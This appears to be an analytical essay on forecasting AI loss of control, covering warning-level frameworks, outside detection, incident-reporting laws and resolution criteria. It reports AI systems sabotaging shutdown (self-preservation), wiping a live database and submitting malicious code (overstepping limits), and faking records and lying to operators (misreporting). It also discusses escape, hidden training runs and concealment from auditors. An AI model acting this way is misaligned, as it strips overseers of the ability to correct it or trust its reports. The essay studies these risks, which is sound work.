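Marking down Jurkovic's forecast in 2031 makes sense only if people would know by then if they had lost control. A system that acts strategically may hide what it has done, and tests may no longer reveal it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that people lose control of some system by the end of 2030, and a 30% chance that they would have noticed such a loss by then. If nobody has noticed one, the chance that it has already happened is still about 7%. People will also date the loss from when they discover it, so forecasts of an early loss will look worse than they were.

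If humans lose control of AI gradually, no single date marks the loss. One careful historian could date it to 2031 and another to 2039, so a forecast of "by 2035" would be right according to one and wrong according to the other. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing a specific criterion, such as the first year when no large country could take air defence back from AI, but they are then forecasting something narrower than loss of control.

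After a severe loss of control, there may be nobody left to score the forecast. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If a takeover that kills everyone doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.09, while someone who said 0% gets a perfect 0. The 0% forecast scores better in every case where someone survives to compare the two. This gives forecasters who care about their record a reason to understate the risk, although an honest forecast is still useful to people deciding what to do now.

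### Six warning levels

National security practitioners split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a way to look for signs of losing control, based on a Cold War method for anticipating missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts first list the behaviours to watch for, called indicators, and then collect documented cases of them. The institute chose seven indicators:

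- scheming
- manipulation of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems
- deception, by misstatement or by leaving out important information
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as network access, permissions or human help
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere, like a chatbot that always agrees with users because agreement earned high ratings
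- drift, a gradual weakening of alignment during use, which might one day include systems changing their own training

The warning level depends on where these behaviours appear and how serious they are:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated or sporadic incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
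| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, two or more indicators in the same system, or behaviour that is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm, or a system that successfully pursues misaligned goals by itself, with effects spreading through connected systems |

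In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. That result alone would justify Level 1. The case of a coding assistant that wiped a company's live database is harder to place. The assistant then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. This belongs at Level 2 as an isolated incident in real use. But the institute sees deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, and the signs of Level 4 include three indicators in one case, concealment, and harm. The level descriptions don't make clear whether one of these signs is enough.

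The levels also depend on a clear division between tests and real use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and so was Mythos 5 when it submitted malicious code to a stranger's project. Both incidents might be placed at Level 1 because they happened during evaluations, even though the targets were real.

Level 5 fits the Institute for Security and Technology's own definition of lost control, because operators can no longer correct the system. Level 4 doesn't require corrections to have failed, though the institute warns that systems at that level may already be in use at scale and may act too fast for people to contain. Other definitions set different thresholds. The EU Code's wording, read literally, could apply at Level 1, whereas Stix and colleagues might not count a Level 4 case, because the "measurable harm" it involves could be only a few thousand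 dollars.

"Level 5 by 2030" would be a clearer forecast than "loss of control by 2030", but somebody would have to declare the level, and the institute took no position on it in February. A system that concealed its behaviour well would also keep the level low. None of the seven indicators covers staff who stop checking an AI's work, so people could become dangerously dependent on AI while the warning level stayed at 0.

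### Looking for traces from outside

In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues asked whether outsiders could detect a loss of control using open-source intelligence, the analysis of information anyone can collect without covert methods. Over twelve weeks they reviewed the literature and conducted 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, weapons monitoring and human rights investigations. They then profiled an uncontrolled AI much as investigators profile a hacking group, by its capabilities, infrastructure and victims.

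Bollinger and colleagues consider two cases. In one, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money. In the other, an institution gives an AI system legitimate access, and the system drifts from what the institution wants. For example, a military logistics system might reroute supplies for months, with a plausible reason each time, until a war reveals that forward positions have too little. They think the second case is more urgent because it requires only abilities that AI already has.

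They identified 12 kinds of trace and recommended developing three methods first. The first is to collect conversations that users post online and search them for scheming or deception. The second is to search public internet records for AI systems that make unexpected connections or copy themselves to new servers. The third is to compare what a system tells its operators with what it does.

Using the first method, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 posted transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. Because the count covers only what people posted, it also depends on how many people used agents and thought their behaviour worth sharing. If the number of such people tripled, incidents per person rose only about 1.6-fold.

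The second method is less practical than the recommendation suggests. Bollinger and colleagues rate its feasibility as low with public sources and high only if regulators can obtain companies' data. Their interviewees had more confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, since an escaped agent would probably depend on one of these models. An agent running entirely on its own hardware, however, would leave almost no outside trace.

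Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They had no confirmed case to test their methods on. The following month's incidents were a partial test and support their caution, because UK AISI used its own network traffic, which outsiders couldn't see, to discover what its agents were doing.

They would not choose any warning level as the point where control is lost, because they regard the loss as a matter of degree and "not a single threshold event". Their methods could give forecasters a measure to track, such as incidents per month, but not a date for the loss of control.

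### Incident reports as data

Companies can see much more than outsiders, and two American states have passed laws requiring them to report some of what they see. California's law gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that it has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). In both states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

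The different start dates could matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of an incident on 1 March 2027 but don't confirm it until 20 March. The New York deadline would be 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and has until 4 April.

The California law's loss-of-control category requires a death or injury. Under another category, which has no such requirement, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That is much closer to what forecasters need, but the category excludes deception in an evaluation designed to produce it. It also covers only deception aimed at the developer, so the fake identities that Mythos 5 used to deceive a software maintainer would not count. According to the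 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 brought New York's law into line with California's.

Neither law would capture a gradual increase in dependence on AI, because no incident would start the reporting period. A company also would not report a deception it had not discovered. The California law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

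The public will see little of what companies do report. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027 and New York from 2028, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. A total of zero could mean that there were no incidents or that nobody noticed them. If California publishes a total of five, forecasters won't know whether the reports concern five companies or one, or whether New York counted the same five.

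### Defining a takeover

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to write precise questions about more extreme outcomes. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in 2023 when 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics tried to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

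The researchers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Those thresholds are precise, but nobody could confirm that a collapse had lasted a million years in time to reward a forecaster. The researchers had also wanted to include permanent dystopias but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened.

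A reader objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe they expected from AI takeover, because AI systems might seize power and leave many people alive while the economy grew enormously. Participants in the study also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the groups' medians were 2045 and 2450. But the reader pointed out that this wording includes futures in which people choose to follow AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests.

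The reader suggested asking instead whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The researchers thought this was a helpful direction. This test would cover a takeover without deaths, which their own definition missed. The reader would also have required that people either had not intended these AIs to succeed them or would regret that choice if they understood the result.

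Nobody can observe either condition directly. A world where AIs could kill everyone but never try may look just like a world where they couldn't. Judges could examine which weapons, power grids and laboratories AI systems run, and whether people can cut off their access, but a strategic system might conceal what it could do. The only conclusive evidence would be an attack, which would come too late. The condition is useful for explaining what people fear, but a forecasting platform would have trouble settling a question based on it.

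### A worked question about self-improvement

The following question is an illustration, not one that any platform has asked: will humans lose control of AI self-improvement at a leading developer by the end of 2030? A first attempt at resolution criteria might be:

> The question resolves yes if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind confirms that, before 1 January 2031, its staff ordered AI systems to stop developing a new model and the work continued for more than 24 hours. Otherwise it resolves no.

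Suppose a login server fails, so the stop command never reaches the chips. Engineers could cut the power but decide to save the work, and the training run continues for 30 hours. The question resolves as yes, but this is a false positive because no AI resisted and people could have stopped the run at any time.

For a false negative, suppose AI systems hide a second training run among a company's approved jobs. Staff order a halt, the run they know about stops, and the company announces that everything worked. The hidden run continues, but the question resolves as no. Better wording would deal with both cases:

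> The question resolves Yes if independent auditors report by 1 July 2031 that, before 1 January 2031, AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind either (a) kept developing a model for more than 24 hours after staff had tried every available way of stopping them, including cutting the power, or (b) developed a model without authorisation and hid it from staff for at least 30 days. It resolves No if auditors checked all three companies' computing records every six months through 2030, ran unannounced shutdown tests, and found neither. Otherwise, the question is void.

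The extra six months give auditors time to discover something that happened in December 2030. The 30-day limit is arbitrary. Part (b) counts a loss that people might easily reverse once they found it, so anyone interested only in permanent losses would need a stricter version. Concealment good enough to fool the auditors would still produce a false negative. The wording also leaves out any new developer that takes the lead before 2030.

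The biggest remaining problem is that the question may well be voided. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical rate of voided questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus at about 8%. They also had an expert check 100 questions written by their automated system. Three had to be voided because the necessary data were unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Those questions covered less than three months of public events, whereas this one depends on companies giving auditors access for years.

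Voiding can also distort the forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that humans lose control in this sense. They expect the question to be voided in 80% of the cases where that happens, perhaps because the company turns the auditors away, and in 40% of the other cases. If the question isn't voided, the chance of a yes is then under 4%. An honest forecaster should enter that lower figure, but a reader who didn't know about the voided cases would think the forecaster was much less worried than they are.

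### Forecasting early signs instead

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by predicting events that people can observe within a few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics had little faith in theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their minds. The worried participants would be reassured if years passed without such a demonstration.

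Forecasters can also build a track record by predicting early signs. As Bosse and colleagues note, it takes many questions to tell whether a forecaster who says 70% is accurate or should have said 60%. A permanent loss of control would happen at most once, but evaluators can supply dozens of questions about replication, concealment and shutdown.

Questions about early signs are only weakly connected to the event itself. The participants expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair. For example, suppose someone gives a 20% chance of eventually losing control and a 40% chance that evaluators find self-copying AI by 2030. They might raise the 20% to 26% if evaluators find it and lower it to 16% if they don't. In 2031 anyone could check the prediction about self-copying, but even a perfect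 record on such questions would not show whether 26% was correct.
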